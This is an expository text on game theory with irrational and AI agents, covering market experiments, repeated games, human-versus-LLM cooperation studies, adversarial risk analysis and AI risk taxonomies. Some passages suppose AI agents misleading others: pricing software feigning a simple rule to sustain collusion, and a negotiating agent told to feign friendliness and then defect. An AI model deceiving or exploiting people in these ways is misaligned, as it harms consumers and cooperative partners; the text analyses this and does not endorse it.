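The rule doesn't help traders who misjudge what something is worth. Psychologists often illustrate the base-rate fallacy, the neglect of how common something is, with a taxi that has knocked down a pedestrian. In the city, 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the taxi was blue. If 100 of the city's taxis drove past, this witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue. The chance that the taxi was blue is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%, but most people put it at about 80%.

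Ganguly, Kagel and Moser (2000) turned this into a market. Traders bought and sold shares that paid 500 francs if a company succeeded and 50 if it failed. They knew how often companies succeeded, and they saw a prediction from an analyst who was right 80% of the time. In most periods the median trader's estimate matched the fallacy or came very close to it, and experience did not cure the traders of it. The effect on prices nevertheless varied, as Fehr and Tyran's account makes clear:

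| Companies that succeed | Analyst predicts | Value to a biased trader | Correct value | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | success | 410 | about 235 | near the biased value |
| 85% | failure | 140 | about 314 | nearer the correct value |
| 85% | success | 410 | about 481 | in between |

In the second row, the rational traders thought the shares were too cheap. Each of them had enough cash to buy every share in the market, so a few could bid the price up. In the first row, they thought the shares were too expensive, but each had started with only two shares to sell and could not sell short (sell borrowed shares and return them later). Once the rational traders had sold their own shares, the biased traders set the price among themselves.

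The researchers did not run this market with short selling, so the explanation remains an inference. It fits another experiment, in which price bubbles became smaller and rarer when each trader could sell up to five borrowed shares. Even without trading restrictions, a market needs some rational traders to correct its prices. Kluger and Wyatt (2003) built a market around another probability puzzle and found that two rational traders out of six were usually enough to bring prices close to the right level, but only a quarter of the groups had that many.

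When a share's value depends only on its dividend, traders' actions are substitutes, because a rational trader sells when others pay too much. If traders can resell the share, its value also depends on what the next buyer will pay. A rational trader may then buy an overpriced share to sell it at an even higher price, which makes traders' actions complements. During the South Sea bubble of 1720, Hoare's Bank in London bought stocks it knew were overpriced and earned more in two years than in the previous twenty.

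In a series of laboratory markets, participants traded a share over 15 periods and always knew the expected value of its remaining dividends. Prices still rose far above that value, sometimes beyond the most the share could pay. Professional traders produced these bubbles as readily as students did. The bubbles mostly disappeared when at least a third of the participants had already been through two crashes.

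### A small chance of an irrational partner

The same reasoning applies to agents with different goals. *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* (Camerer and Fehr, 2006) argues that a selfish minority can make cooperation collapse if its behaviour gives the others an incentive to act selfishly too, and that a minority that cares about others can make a selfish majority cooperate. For example, if most people in a village help to clear a shared ditch as long as their neighbours do, two idlers may be enough to end the work. The work may continue, however, if two other villagers refuse to lend tools to idlers.

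An irrational agent can affect the result without even being present, if others think it might be. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, tried to explain why people in experiments cooperate for many rounds when in theory they shouldn't. Suppose the shopkeeper and the online seller's software each set a price every morning, at the original wholesale price of €6, and the coffee market will close for good after 365 days. On the last day both will charge €9, because there is no future cooperation to protect. Both know this, so they also charge €9 the day before, since nothing they do then can affect the last day. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first. The sellers therefore never charge €10, provided both are rational, both know this, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

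Now suppose the shopkeeper sees a 10% chance that the software follows a fixed rule called tit-for-tat instead of choosing rationally. Tit-for-tat charges €10 on the first day and then copies the rival's price from the day before. The shopkeeper's doubt changes how rational software behaves. If it undercuts the shopkeeper, it reveals that it is rational, and both charge €9 from then on. If it acts like tit-for-tat, the shopkeeper remains unsure and has a reason to stay at €10.

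Kreps and colleagues prove a limit on how long the undercutting can last. They set the payoff when both undercut at 0 and the payoff when both cooperate at 1. Let a be what an agent gets by undercutting a cooperative partner, b what the partner then gets, and δ the chance of facing a tit-for-tat player. Leaving aside equilibria that another equilibrium would improve on for at least one player at no cost to the other, nobody undercuts while more than

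1 + (2a − 4b + 2δ) / δ

rounds remain. In the coffee market, one unit is €50, so a = 3 and b = −3. With δ = 0.1 the formula gives 183 days, and both sellers therefore charge €10 for at least the first 182 days of the year. If the market ran for ten years, the limit would still be 183 days before the end.

When the doubt is smaller, the relationship must last longer before the formula guarantees any cooperation. With δ = 0.01, undercutting could last up to 1,803 days, nearly five years, so a one-year market has no such guarantee. The true period of undercutting may be much shorter, because the formula gives a loose upper limit. In an example where the partner certainly plays tit-for-tat, the formula allows up to ten rounds of cheating, but a rational player would cheat only in the last round.

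The sellers may cooperate even when the shopkeeper knows that the software is rational. If the software isn't certain that the shopkeeper knows, it still gains by pretending to be simple, and the shopkeeper gains by seeming to believe it. Their successful cooperation is collusion that costs the town €100 a day, and it comes from a suspicion that the software is simple, which may be false.

If the shopkeeper suspects only that the online seller might enjoy cooperating, cooperation is no longer guaranteed, because this is a doubt about the seller's goals within each round and not about its decision rule. Rational sellers can then cooperate only if each has this kind of doubt about the other, and even then undercutting from the first day is also an equilibrium.

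### What people expect of AI opponents

In Fehr and Tyran's experiment, people adjusted their prices quickly when they knew their opponents were rational computers. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) examines whether people also see language models as rational. In the study, 72 students played the two-thirds game in groups of three for a prize of £3, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

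The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. The share who guessed 0, the equilibrium, rose from 4.2% against people to 15.3% against the models. Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six explained that a model could reason its way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize.

Practice may explain some of the difference, because students always played the games against people first. In the three sessions where students had played several rounds before the relevant game against people, the gap in average guesses shrank to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The rise in guesses of zero was somewhat more robust.

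The students had overestimated their opponents, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which both guessed 50. The error did no harm in this game, because any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50. Even a guess of 0 wins, because the target is then 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. In a price-setting game, the same mistake could reduce a firm's earnings. A firm that cut its price at once, expecting its rivals' software to do the same, would earn less than it could have for as long as the rivals' prices stayed unchanged.

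### Live experiments on cooperation with AI

Earlier researchers found that people often cooperate less with a machine than with a person, even though they expect both to be equally cooperative, and that they feel less guilty about exploiting the machine. These results come mostly from single encounters without conversation. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested whether talking changes this behaviour. In the laboratory, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the rest against each other. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if neither did. If only one defected, the defector got 37 points and the partner got none. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so nobody knew which would be the last.

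| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | once, before the first round | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | before every round | 85% |
| another person | before every round | about 8 points less than with GPT-5.2 |

The advantage over human partners was borderline statistically significant, and Anwar and Georgalos could no longer detect it in the last three of the seven games. They conclude that people who can talk to an AI partner cooperate with it at least as much as with a person. The study didn't include people playing each other without talking, so it can't show whether the 49% reflects a reluctance to cooperate with machines.

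People also seemed to use different strategies against the AI than against other people. When they could chat every round, the most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, which an estimated 40% of players used, while none used it against the AI. The most common strategy against the AI was to cooperate whatever happened, which an estimated 40% did, compared with 15% against a person. These estimates are uncertain because someone who would retaliate looks the same as someone who wouldn't until the partner defects, and GPT-5.2 rarely defected first. When cooperation broke down, a person had nearly always defected first, and the model then punished for longer than people do.

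If people cooperate unconditionally with AI partners, they are safe with a model that behaves like GPT-5.2, but a model that behaves differently could easily exploit them. For example, a company could instruct a negotiating agent to be friendly for ten rounds and then defect. The experiment doesn't test this, but people carried out only about half of their threats when their partner defected, which suggests that they would respond weakly.

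### An equilibrium for mixed play

Experiments cover only a few games, so a general formula for play between people and AI would be useful. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) proposes one that combines the logit model of noisy choice with correlated equilibrium. In its equilibrium form, the logit model assumes that each agent's noise is independent of everyone else's. In a correlated equilibrium, agents' actions can depend on a shared signal. For example, a traffic light at a junction shows green to one driver and red to the other, and neither gains by ignoring it.

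In the combined version, an agent may follow its signal even if ignoring it would bring a small gain. The analyst sets an upper limit on that gain for each agent and each action. Usually many patterns of joint behaviour satisfy the limits. The formula selects the one that spreads probability most evenly over the possible outcomes, which always gives exactly one prediction.

Zhao and colleagues tested it on twelve two-player games with two actions each that already had human results. They added 201,600 decisions by six OpenAI models. The error below measures the gap between predicted and observed frequencies, where 0 is a perfect match.

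| Players | Error of the new formula | Error of logit equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| two people | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| two AI models | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| a person and an AI model | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The new formula also did better in six of seven games with more actions, and in all 56 combinations of models in a three-player game. It tended to do worse when models nearly always chose the same action, because it favours evenly spread behaviour.

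The new formula was meant for people playing against AI, but it performed worse in those cases. However, no person in this study played against a model. Zhao and colleagues constructed the cases by multiplying frequencies they had recorded separately. If people chose "up" 60% of the time and a model chose "left" 70% of the time, they assigned the combination a frequency of 42%. This makes the two players' choices independent, as logit equilibrium assumes, so the data contained no connection between them for the new formula to capture. The cases also leave out any change in people's behaviour when they know they face an AI, which both live experiments suggest is substantial.

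The victories should also be discounted somewhat, because Zhao and colleagues judged each formula on the same data they had fitted it to. In a game with two actions each, the new formula has four adjustable limits, while logit equilibrium has one adjustable number. Only three of the four outcome frequencies are independent, so a good fit to people's play is not very surprising. Both formulas described AI play far less well than human play, which is more informative. An analyst who wants to predict a particular model's choices should probably observe that model before relying on either formula.

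### Copies of the same model

Two copies of one model can act alike without communicating. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), players were rewarded for making the same choice as a partner. Copies of a model matched 72% of the time, and people matched 31% of the time. When players were rewarded for choosing differently, copies still made the same choice 27% of the time, far more often than people did.

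Copies are therefore well suited to tasks where agents benefit from making the same choice, such as agreeing on a meeting place, but they cause problems where agents need to spread out. If every driver's navigation program detects the same empty side road and sends its driver there, the road fills up, even though each program's advice would have been good for one car. When actions are substitutes, rational agents normally reduce an error by acting to offset it, but a large group of copies that all do so at the same moment can overcorrect and create a new error in the opposite direction.

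Opponents can also learn the habits that agents share. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) examines games in which a player should be unpredictable, like a footballer taking penalties. In equilibrium, the footballer chooses how often to shoot left so that the goalkeeper gains nothing by favouring either side. A bonus for goals on the left should therefore change the goalkeeper's behaviour and not the footballer's. However, several language models changed their play in response to their own rewards, as people do. If different companies use the same model, a rival who learns its habits by playing against one company may be able to exploit the others. The rival could also be an AI agent, since the stronger models tested by Wang and colleagues found fixed patterns faster than people did.

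### Before calling irrationality a danger

The outcome that rational agents reach may be the harmful one. With coffee at €8.50 wholesale, two rational sellers can settle at €10. If one of them has always charged €9 and never reconsiders, the other's best reply is also €9, and the town saves €100 a day. The seller who never reconsiders loses €50 a day in profit, but an analyst who is protecting the town's coffee drinkers has no reason to correct the habit.

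If the irrational behaviour does cause harm, the size of the harm depends on how strongly the other agents respond, which is the number b in the arithmetic above. The analyst has to estimate b for the particular decision, since the same people's choices can be substitutes when they buy a share for its dividend and complements when they buy it to resell. It also helps to know whether the irrational agents err in the same direction, because the errors of many shopkeepers who each guess badly may largely cancel out, but those of shops that use the same faulty pricing program will not.

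Rational agents also need the means to correct an error. In the share markets they needed cash or borrowed shares, and outside the laboratory they need time as well. A fund manager who bets against an overpriced share can be right about its value and still lose customers if the price rises for another year. Rational sellers who expect a correction to take that long may go along with the error.

Finally, the analyst has to find out what the agents believe about one another, because counting the irrational agents doesn't reveal this. Fehr and Tyran separated such beliefs from actual irrationality by giving people opponents they knew to be rational. A company could run a similar test before it connects its purchasing agent to its suppliers' agents. It could run the agent twice against the same simulated suppliers, with instructions that describe them as rational in only one of the runs. If the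 agent's offers change, part of the risk lies in what it assumes about the suppliers, and fixing the suppliers' software would not remove that part.

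## Planning against an opponent whose way of deciding is unknown

A company that wants to keep burglars out has to place its locks and guards without knowing how the burglars will choose a target, and it can't run experiments on them to find out. Burglars, unlike frost, also respond to precautions. Planners often ignore such responses, even at the highest levels of national security, according to *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021). Game theory accounts for these responses, but usually by assuming that the players choose best replies and know a good deal about each other's goals.

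Adversarial risk analysis assumes that the opponent thinks strategically, but not that the two sides reach an equilibrium. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, developed it with counterterrorism and competition between companies in mind. The analyst advises only one side. They model how the opponent decides, use the model to assign probabilities to the opponent's possible actions, and then look for the action that is best on average for the side they advise. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, compare this to asking for a raise. A sensible employee first works out what the boss values, and will probably be disappointed if that guess is wrong.

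### Three kinds of uncertainty

Suppose that the coffee wholesaler has two warehouses but only one night guard, and that a gang of burglars is active in the area. The wholesaler faces three kinds of uncertainty:

- Aleatory uncertainty is about the outcome once both sides have chosen. Even if the gang breaks into an unguarded warehouse, its van may fail to start.
- Epistemic uncertainty is about the opponent's goals, beliefs and resources, such as whether the gang wants coffee or cash and how likely it thinks it is to be caught.
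- Concept uncertainty is about how the opponent decides. The gang may compare the two warehouses carefully, go back to the one it knows, or toss a coin.

Conventional risk analysis handles aleatory uncertainty. Game theorists have been able to handle epistemic uncertainty since 1967, when John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games in which players don't know each other's goals. Concept uncertainty is harder for game theorists to handle because a standard game-theoretic model fixes the players' decision rule in advance.

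### From the opponent's problem to a decision

The method has four steps:

1. Model the opponent's problem. The wholesaler lists what the gang could do, what it would gain or lose each way, and what it could find out about the guard.
2. Put probabilities on the unknowns. The gang's profit from a break-in might lie anywhere between €10,000 and €50,000, for example. Each decision rule that the gang might use also gets a probability.
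3. Derive a distribution over the opponent's actions. A computer draws one possible gang from these ranges, works out what that gang would do, and repeats this thousands of times. If 700 of 1,000 simulated gangs choose warehouse B, the probability of an attack on B is 70%.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the results to the defender, weighted by their probabilities.

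For a defensive action d, the expected utility is

U(d) = Σₐ p(a | d) × Σₛ p(s | d, a) × u(d, a, s)

Here a is the opponent's action, s is the outcome, and u(d, a, s) is how good the result is for the defender. Aleatory uncertainty enters through p(s | d, a), the probability of each outcome given both sides' actions. The other two kinds enter through p(a | d), the probability that the opponent does a when the defender does d. If the opponent can neither see nor predict the defence, p(a | d) is the same for every d.

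When the opponent may be using any of several decision rules, the analyst averages over them:

p(a | d) = Σₖ wₖ × pₖ(a | d)

where wₖ is the probability of rule k. As an example, Banks and colleagues suggest giving one-third each to an opponent who seeks an equilibrium, one who doesn't think strategically, and one who assumes that the defender doesn't. Noisy choice, as in the logit model, can be another rule on the list.

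### One guard and two warehouses

A break-in costs the wholesaler €100,000 at warehouse A and €40,000 at warehouse B if the warehouse is unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded. If the gang always anticipates the defence, for instance by watching the gates, it will attack whichever warehouse has no guard. The wholesaler then loses €40,000 if it guards A and €100,000 if it guards B, so it should guard A.

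But the wholesaler may think it more likely that the gang attacks B from habit, perhaps because it has always used the road past B. With a probability of 0.6 for habit, 0.2 for a random choice and 0.2 for anticipation, the expected losses in thousands of euros are:

| How the gang decides | Probability | Guard at A | Guard at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| attacks B from habit | 0.6 | 40 | 0 |
| picks at random | 0.2 | 20 | 50 |
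| anticipates the defence | 0.2 | 40 | 100 |
| Expected loss | | 36 | 30 |

The guard should now go to B, although a break-in there does less damage.

The table also gives the point where the choice flips back. Guarding B saves 40 if the gang follows habit, but costs an extra 30 if it picks at random and an extra 60 if it anticipates. Guarding B is therefore better when

40 × P(habit) > 30 × P(random) + 60 × P(anticipates)

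| Habit | Random | Anticipates | Guard at A | Guard at B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 36 | 30 | B |
| 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 36 | 36 | equal |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 36 | 40 | A |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 40 | 40 | equal |

A shift of six percentage points from habit to anticipation removes the advantage of guarding B. The wholesaler is unlikely to know the probabilities that precisely. But near the point where the better choice changes, a wrong choice adds little to the expected loss. In the third row, guarding B instead of A adds only €4,000, though it also makes a €100,000 loss possible.

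### Cybercriminals, insurgents and disinformation

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues work through an invented case in which a computer user needs to connect to a site. A safe route costs €150,000. A risky route is free, or costs €50,000 with a security key that reduces the damage from an attack. The user doesn't know how much an attack would cost a criminal, how much the criminal would gain, or how much the criminal likes risk.

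In a million simulated cases, the criminal attacked the unprotected connection 66% of the time and the protected one 23% of the time. The best choice was the risky route with the key, and it remains best even if the estimates are quite far off. Given how the user values the results, the safe route becomes better only if the chance of an attack on the protected connection exceeds about 79%, and doing without the key only if the chance of an attack on the unprotected connection is below about 17%. However, all the simulated criminals maximise their expected utility, so the case includes no concept uncertainty.

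*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a military commander who moves a convoy through a six-by-six grid of streets during an insurgency, without knowing how the insurgents' leader makes decisions. The commander gains value by reaching each junction and loses some by travelling each road. At every turn, the insurgents' leader can reduce the value of one neighbouring junction by 30%. A simple opponent picks the most valuable junction. An opponent who thinks one step further generally picks the second most valuable, expecting the commander to avoid the obvious one. The commander starts with no view about which type is more likely and revises the probability after each move.

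The commander did better by considering the ways the opponent might think and by having accurate beliefs about the costs and gains. But every simulated opponent was one of the two types the commander had considered, so the result doesn't show how the method performs against an opponent who thinks differently.

A defender using this method may also find that it is best not to respond. In *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games*, Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2025) examine an imaginary government whose citizens may catch a disease because of a disinformation campaign. The government is uncertain about the attacker's goals and beliefs. If it can hardly recognise the campaign, it should usually spend almost nothing on countermeasures, because they wouldn't work. If the attack is at 90% of full intensity or more, it should spend nearly the whole budget, even though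 the spending is inefficient, because so many infections could have severe consequences.

Sometimes the opponent works for the defender. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, analyse an organisation that faces a malicious employee. Strict security may deter this person, but it can also make honest employees feel distrusted, and they may then get round the rules in ways that make an attack easier. For this reason, one of the paper's two models includes the organisation's culture. It doesn't represent each honest employee as an agent, because an attacker meets a different mix of people every time.

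### Where the probabilities come from

One objection is that the method replaces a doubtful assumption about equilibrium with made-up numbers, since analysts can't survey burglars and terrorists about their goals.

Analysts can sometimes use past behaviour to estimate what an opponent will do next. One simple formula adds the recorded cases of each action to a small imaginary starting count, then divides by the total for all actions. If the wholesaler starts with one break-in at each warehouse and then records eight at B and two at A, the estimated probability of B next time is (1 + 8) / (2 + 10), or 75%. This assumes that the gang isn't reacting to the guard. Without such records, analysts ask experts to stand in for the opponent, for instance by ranking the actions as they think the opponent would. A computer can then look for goals that fit the rankings.

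Ríos Insua and colleagues argue that experts find it easier to answer several small questions about an opponent's costs, gains and chances than one large question about the probability of an attack. Forecasting research gives some support to breaking up questions in general. The paper's own evidence is much weaker than it looks, because its main comparison is between two different kinds of variance (a measure of spread). The direct estimate of the attack probability has a variance of 0.056, which reflects how little the expert knows about the attacker. The estimate built from smaller questions has a variance of 0.000022, which reflects only how much the answer varies when the computer repeats the same simulation with the same assumptions. With 10,000 draws in each run and an attack probability of two-thirds, that variance has to be about ⅔ × ⅓ / 10,000 = 0.000022, and more draws would reduce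 it without anyone learning more about the attacker. Ríos Insua and colleagues left experiments with real experts for later.

A more convincing reply is that the decision may not require exact probabilities. A wholesaler who is confident that habit is more than 60% likely can guard B without estimating the probabilities of the other two rules, because B is still the better choice even if all the remaining probability goes to anticipation.

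### Guessing what the opponent guesses

Now suppose the gang can't see the guard but can try to predict the wholesaler's plan. If the wholesaler guards B because the gang usually goes there, a clever gang will go to A. A wholesaler who foresees this will guard A, and an even cleverer gang will go to B. To predict the gang, the wholesaler needs to know what the gang expects the wholesaler to do, which depends on what the gang thinks the wholesaler expects, and so on.

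In their overview, Banks and colleagues recommend stopping the chain of reasoning where the analyst runs out of information and treating the remaining possibilities as about equally likely. They add that people rarely reason more than two steps ahead, except in highly structured games such as chess. Camacho and colleagues stop at two steps for the defender. That limit is reasonable against an opponent who decides quickly, but experiments on quick decisions are weaker evidence about a gang that has months to plan. In the warehouse case, each further step switches the building where the guard is sent, so the stopping point can determine the answer.

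Adversarial risk analysis takes more work than standard approaches, as *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) acknowledges. But it can require fewer estimates than game theory. Joshi and colleagues point out that in a basic game where n players all choose at once, advising one player takes n − 1 probability distributions, whereas a Bayesian game takes n × (n − 1). With five players, that is 4 distributions instead of 20.

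An opponent who adapts to the defender's model is a more serious problem. In the example of the gang that may be watching the gates, the guard might be at A while B is broken into repeatedly. Both a habitual gang and one that anticipates the defence would do this, so the break-ins make a random gang less likely but leave the odds between the other two at three to one in favour of habit. The expected loss from guarding B falls towards €25,000, while the expected loss from guarding A rises towards €40,000. The wholesaler moves the guard to B, and if the gang was watching all along, it takes €100,000 from A. Only then can the wholesaler rule out habit and move the guard back.

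A gang that understood how the wholesaler learns could deliberately behave predictably to mislead the wholesaler, much as rational pricing software can gain by acting like tit-for-tat. The convoy commander learns from experience similarly, but the simulated insurgents don't try to mislead the commander about their type. A defender can partly allow for deception by giving more weight to anticipation whenever the opponent has had time to study the defence.

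### Worst-case and equilibrium planning

Worst-case planning chooses the defence with the smallest maximum loss, so it needs no probabilities over opponents. In the warehouse case, it always sends the guard to A, which limits the wholesaler's loss to €40,000. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies a version of this to attacks on financial systems that use AI agents. It considers attacker types with different aims and costs, including one that wants to do as much harm as possible. It assumes that each type knows how the defence works and chooses its best response, and it measures the risk using the response that is worst for the defender.

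Worst-case planning is sensible when a loss would be ruinous or when attackers can study the defence at leisure, but it can be expensive otherwise. If the wholesaler were 99% sure that the attacker acts from habit rather than anticipation, guarding B would have an expected loss of €1,000, against €40,000 for guarding A. Worst-case planning also requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which attackers to consider.

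Banks and colleagues criticise equilibrium analysis for producing pessimistic and expensive solutions, and for giving the analyst no clear way to choose between several equilibria. They concede that none of their objections is decisive, and the warehouse case gives a reason to agree. If the gang can't see where the guard is on a given night, the wholesaler can pick the guard's location at random each evening, choosing A with probability 5/7. An attack on A then costs 2/7 × €100,000 on average, and an attack on B costs 5/7 × €40,000. Both come to about €28,600, so the expected loss is the same whichever warehouse the gang attacks, even if it knows the odds.

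This is an equilibrium strategy of the kind John von Neumann analysed in 1928 for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Its expected loss is lower than that of either fixed choice in the original example (€36,000 and €30,000), and it requires no theory about the gang. A defender who can keep each night's choice secret should therefore work out this figure before modelling the opponent. Modelling is useful when the defender knows enough to improve on it. For example, if the probabilities are 0.8 for habit and 0.1 for each of the other rules, always guarding B has an expected loss of only €15,000.

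In 1982 Harsanyi objected to the approach that adversarial risk analysis builds on. He argued that players who know their opponents are rational ignore that knowledge if they treat the opponents' choices as ordinary uncertain events. An analyst using adversarial risk analysis can include that knowledge by giving weight only to rational decision rules. Banks and colleagues show that the method then leads to the same action as Harsanyi's own theory when the opponent sees the defence before acting and always maximises expected utility. The recommended actions can differ when both sides act at once, or when the opponent may not be maximising anything.

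### When the opponent is an AI agent

The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that established frameworks for cyber risk assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics, and don't account for AI systems that attack on their own. *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier attempt to update such a framework, but it concentrates on AI as something to protect, such as a self-driving car's vision system, or as a tool for human attackers.

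The formula does not require a human opponent, and software should be easier to predict in one respect. If an attacker's agent runs on a publicly available model, the defender can give that model the same problem thousands of times and count its choices, which isn't possible with burglars. The defender still has to guess what instructions the agent's principal gave it, and has to repeat the count when the developer updates the model.

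## How existing schemes classify agents

In the warehouse case, the wholesaler could weigh a habitual, a random and a calculating gang because its list of possible opponents was short. An analyst who faces people, companies and software at once needs a longer list. Several published classifications could supply one, but they serve different purposes. Some classify risks, harms or failures and include agents only as causes.

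### Four tests for a classification

A classification for risk work should do four things:

- cover every case;
- put each case in one place only, so that nobody counts it twice;
- give the same result whoever applies it;
- separate cases that behave differently, especially in how they respond to a safeguard.

On paper, a scheme can easily give every case exactly one category, because an "other" category can take any case that fits nowhere else or in two places. A scheme can do this, and be easy to check, yet still be useless. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of AI risks to society, gives the example of sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Every harm falls into exactly one of the two groups, and anyone can check which, but the grouping doesn't help in choosing a remedy.

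Researchers often measure the third property with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two people each put 80% of cases in category A and 20% in category B, and agree on 90% of them. Chance alone would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

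### When a person and a corporation are both "human"

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, including the report by Hammond and colleagues. Their causal taxonomy sorts each risk by three questions:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which entity causes it? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Is it an expected result of pursuing a goal? | intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
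| When does it occur? | before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of the risks in this way. Most of the rest lacked detail or didn't meet their definition of a risk, such as an entry reading only "Governance - Regulation". They coded each risk as its source presented it, so the percentages describe what people have written about and don't show that AI systems cause 42% of the harm.

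A risk is "human" if it results from "a decision or action made by humans". Examples include choosing poor training data, designing a system maliciously and using one improperly. Corporations have no category of their own, so "human" covers both a corporation that releases an untested product to beat a rival and a fraudster who imitates somebody's voice. The fraudster may fear prison, but a corporation can't be imprisoned, and replacing its chief executive wouldn't remove the pressure to beat the rival. A corporation may even make a decision that no director wanted, as in the example of the wholesaler's board and its three conditions.

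This affects the advice that the scheme supports. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions through training requirements, and risks from AI systems through technical standards. Training may well help an employee who uses a chatbot carelessly, but it would do little about a company that releases products early because its competitors do. About 560 of the coded risks are "human", and the entity column doesn't show how many come from companies. A second taxonomy in the repository, which sorts risks by type of harm, captures some of this information with a category for competition between AI developers or states.

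The "other" category has a similar problem. It combines risks that arise from people and AI systems acting on each other with risks whose cause was unclear or unstated, so someone studying mixed populations can't extract the first group from the 21%. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from interactions between people and AI systems and that existing frameworks rarely explain them. Only 7% of the frameworks cover multi-agent risks.

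The causal taxonomy places each risk only once, because any risk that fits two answers goes under "other". Its coverage depends on the literature it draws on. Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, used the repository as a template for an Indian database but found that the repository draws mostly on Western and commercial settings. They name caste-based bias as a risk missing from Western taxonomies. One reviewer coded each risk, discussing some with the team, and nobody has yet tested the taxonomy with outside coders, so it is unknown whether different people would code the risks alike.

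### Where a careless company fits

Security specialists have long separated people from organisations. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, did so in its 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, also known as SP 800-30. The guide helps an organisation to assess threats to its computer systems, and it sorts the sources of those threats into four types:

| Type | What it includes |
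|---|---|
| Adversarial | individuals (outsiders and several grades of insider), groups, organisations (competitors, suppliers, partners, customers) and nation-states |
| Accidental | mistakes by users and administrators in their everyday work |
| Structural | failures of equipment, software, or controls such as cooling and power |
| Environmental | natural and man-made disasters, and failures of outside infrastructure |

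Under the guide, the analyst rates adversaries on capability, intent and targeting, and estimates how likely they are to *start* an attack. For the other three types, the analyst rates only how far the effects would reach and estimates how likely the event is to *occur*. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for adversaries changing their plans in response to a safeguard. The guide's separation of adversaries from the other types is close to the distinction between a burglar and a frost, and is its main strength on the fourth test.

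The division between the types is less convincing. Bombing is in the environmental category with floods and earthquakes, although a bomber, unlike a flood, chooses a target. One definition in NIST's glossary entry for *threat source* gives "threat agent" as a synonym, which would make an earthquake an agent.

Organisations appear only as adversaries, and accidents are treated only as mistakes by individuals. A supplier whose badly designed routine wipes a customer's records is hard to place, because it meant no harm and perhaps no single employee made a mistake. The *Challenger* launch would also be hard to place if Vaughan is right that managers were largely following the rules. Software appears only as something that breaks down through ageing, lack of resources or conditions it wasn't built for, which describes a crashed server better than an AI agent that takes its instructions too far.

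NIST offers the list as a starting point for organisations to adapt, so an analyst could add the missing types. NIST has also begun work on AI agents. *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), a set of slides from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, reports that a request for information about agent security drew over 500 responses, which will inform a set of controls for these systems. These controls are safeguards, so adding them doesn't by itself change the list of threat sources.

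Critch and Russell do have a place for careless companies, provided that the harm affects a whole society. They ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the people or organisations that created the technology:

| Question | Answer | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for the technology? | no | 1. diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | no | 2. bigger than expected |
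| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | no | 3. worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | no | 4. wilful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | no | 5. criminal weaponisation |
| | yes | 6. state weaponisation |

An analyst answers the questions in order and stops at the first "no". Because every question has only two answers, each societal harm is assigned to exactly one type. Engineers use the same principle in fault trees, which trace a failure back through its possible causes.

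The first question is the most useful for multi-agent work. Its example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. No single company's intentions explain the crash. Critch and Russell criticise an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for assuming that a system's creators have a single intention. Slattery and colleagues later based their own taxonomy on an updated version of Yampolskiy's. They still record only one answer on intent for each risk, so a crash that several firms caused for different reasons can only be classified as "unintentional" or "other".

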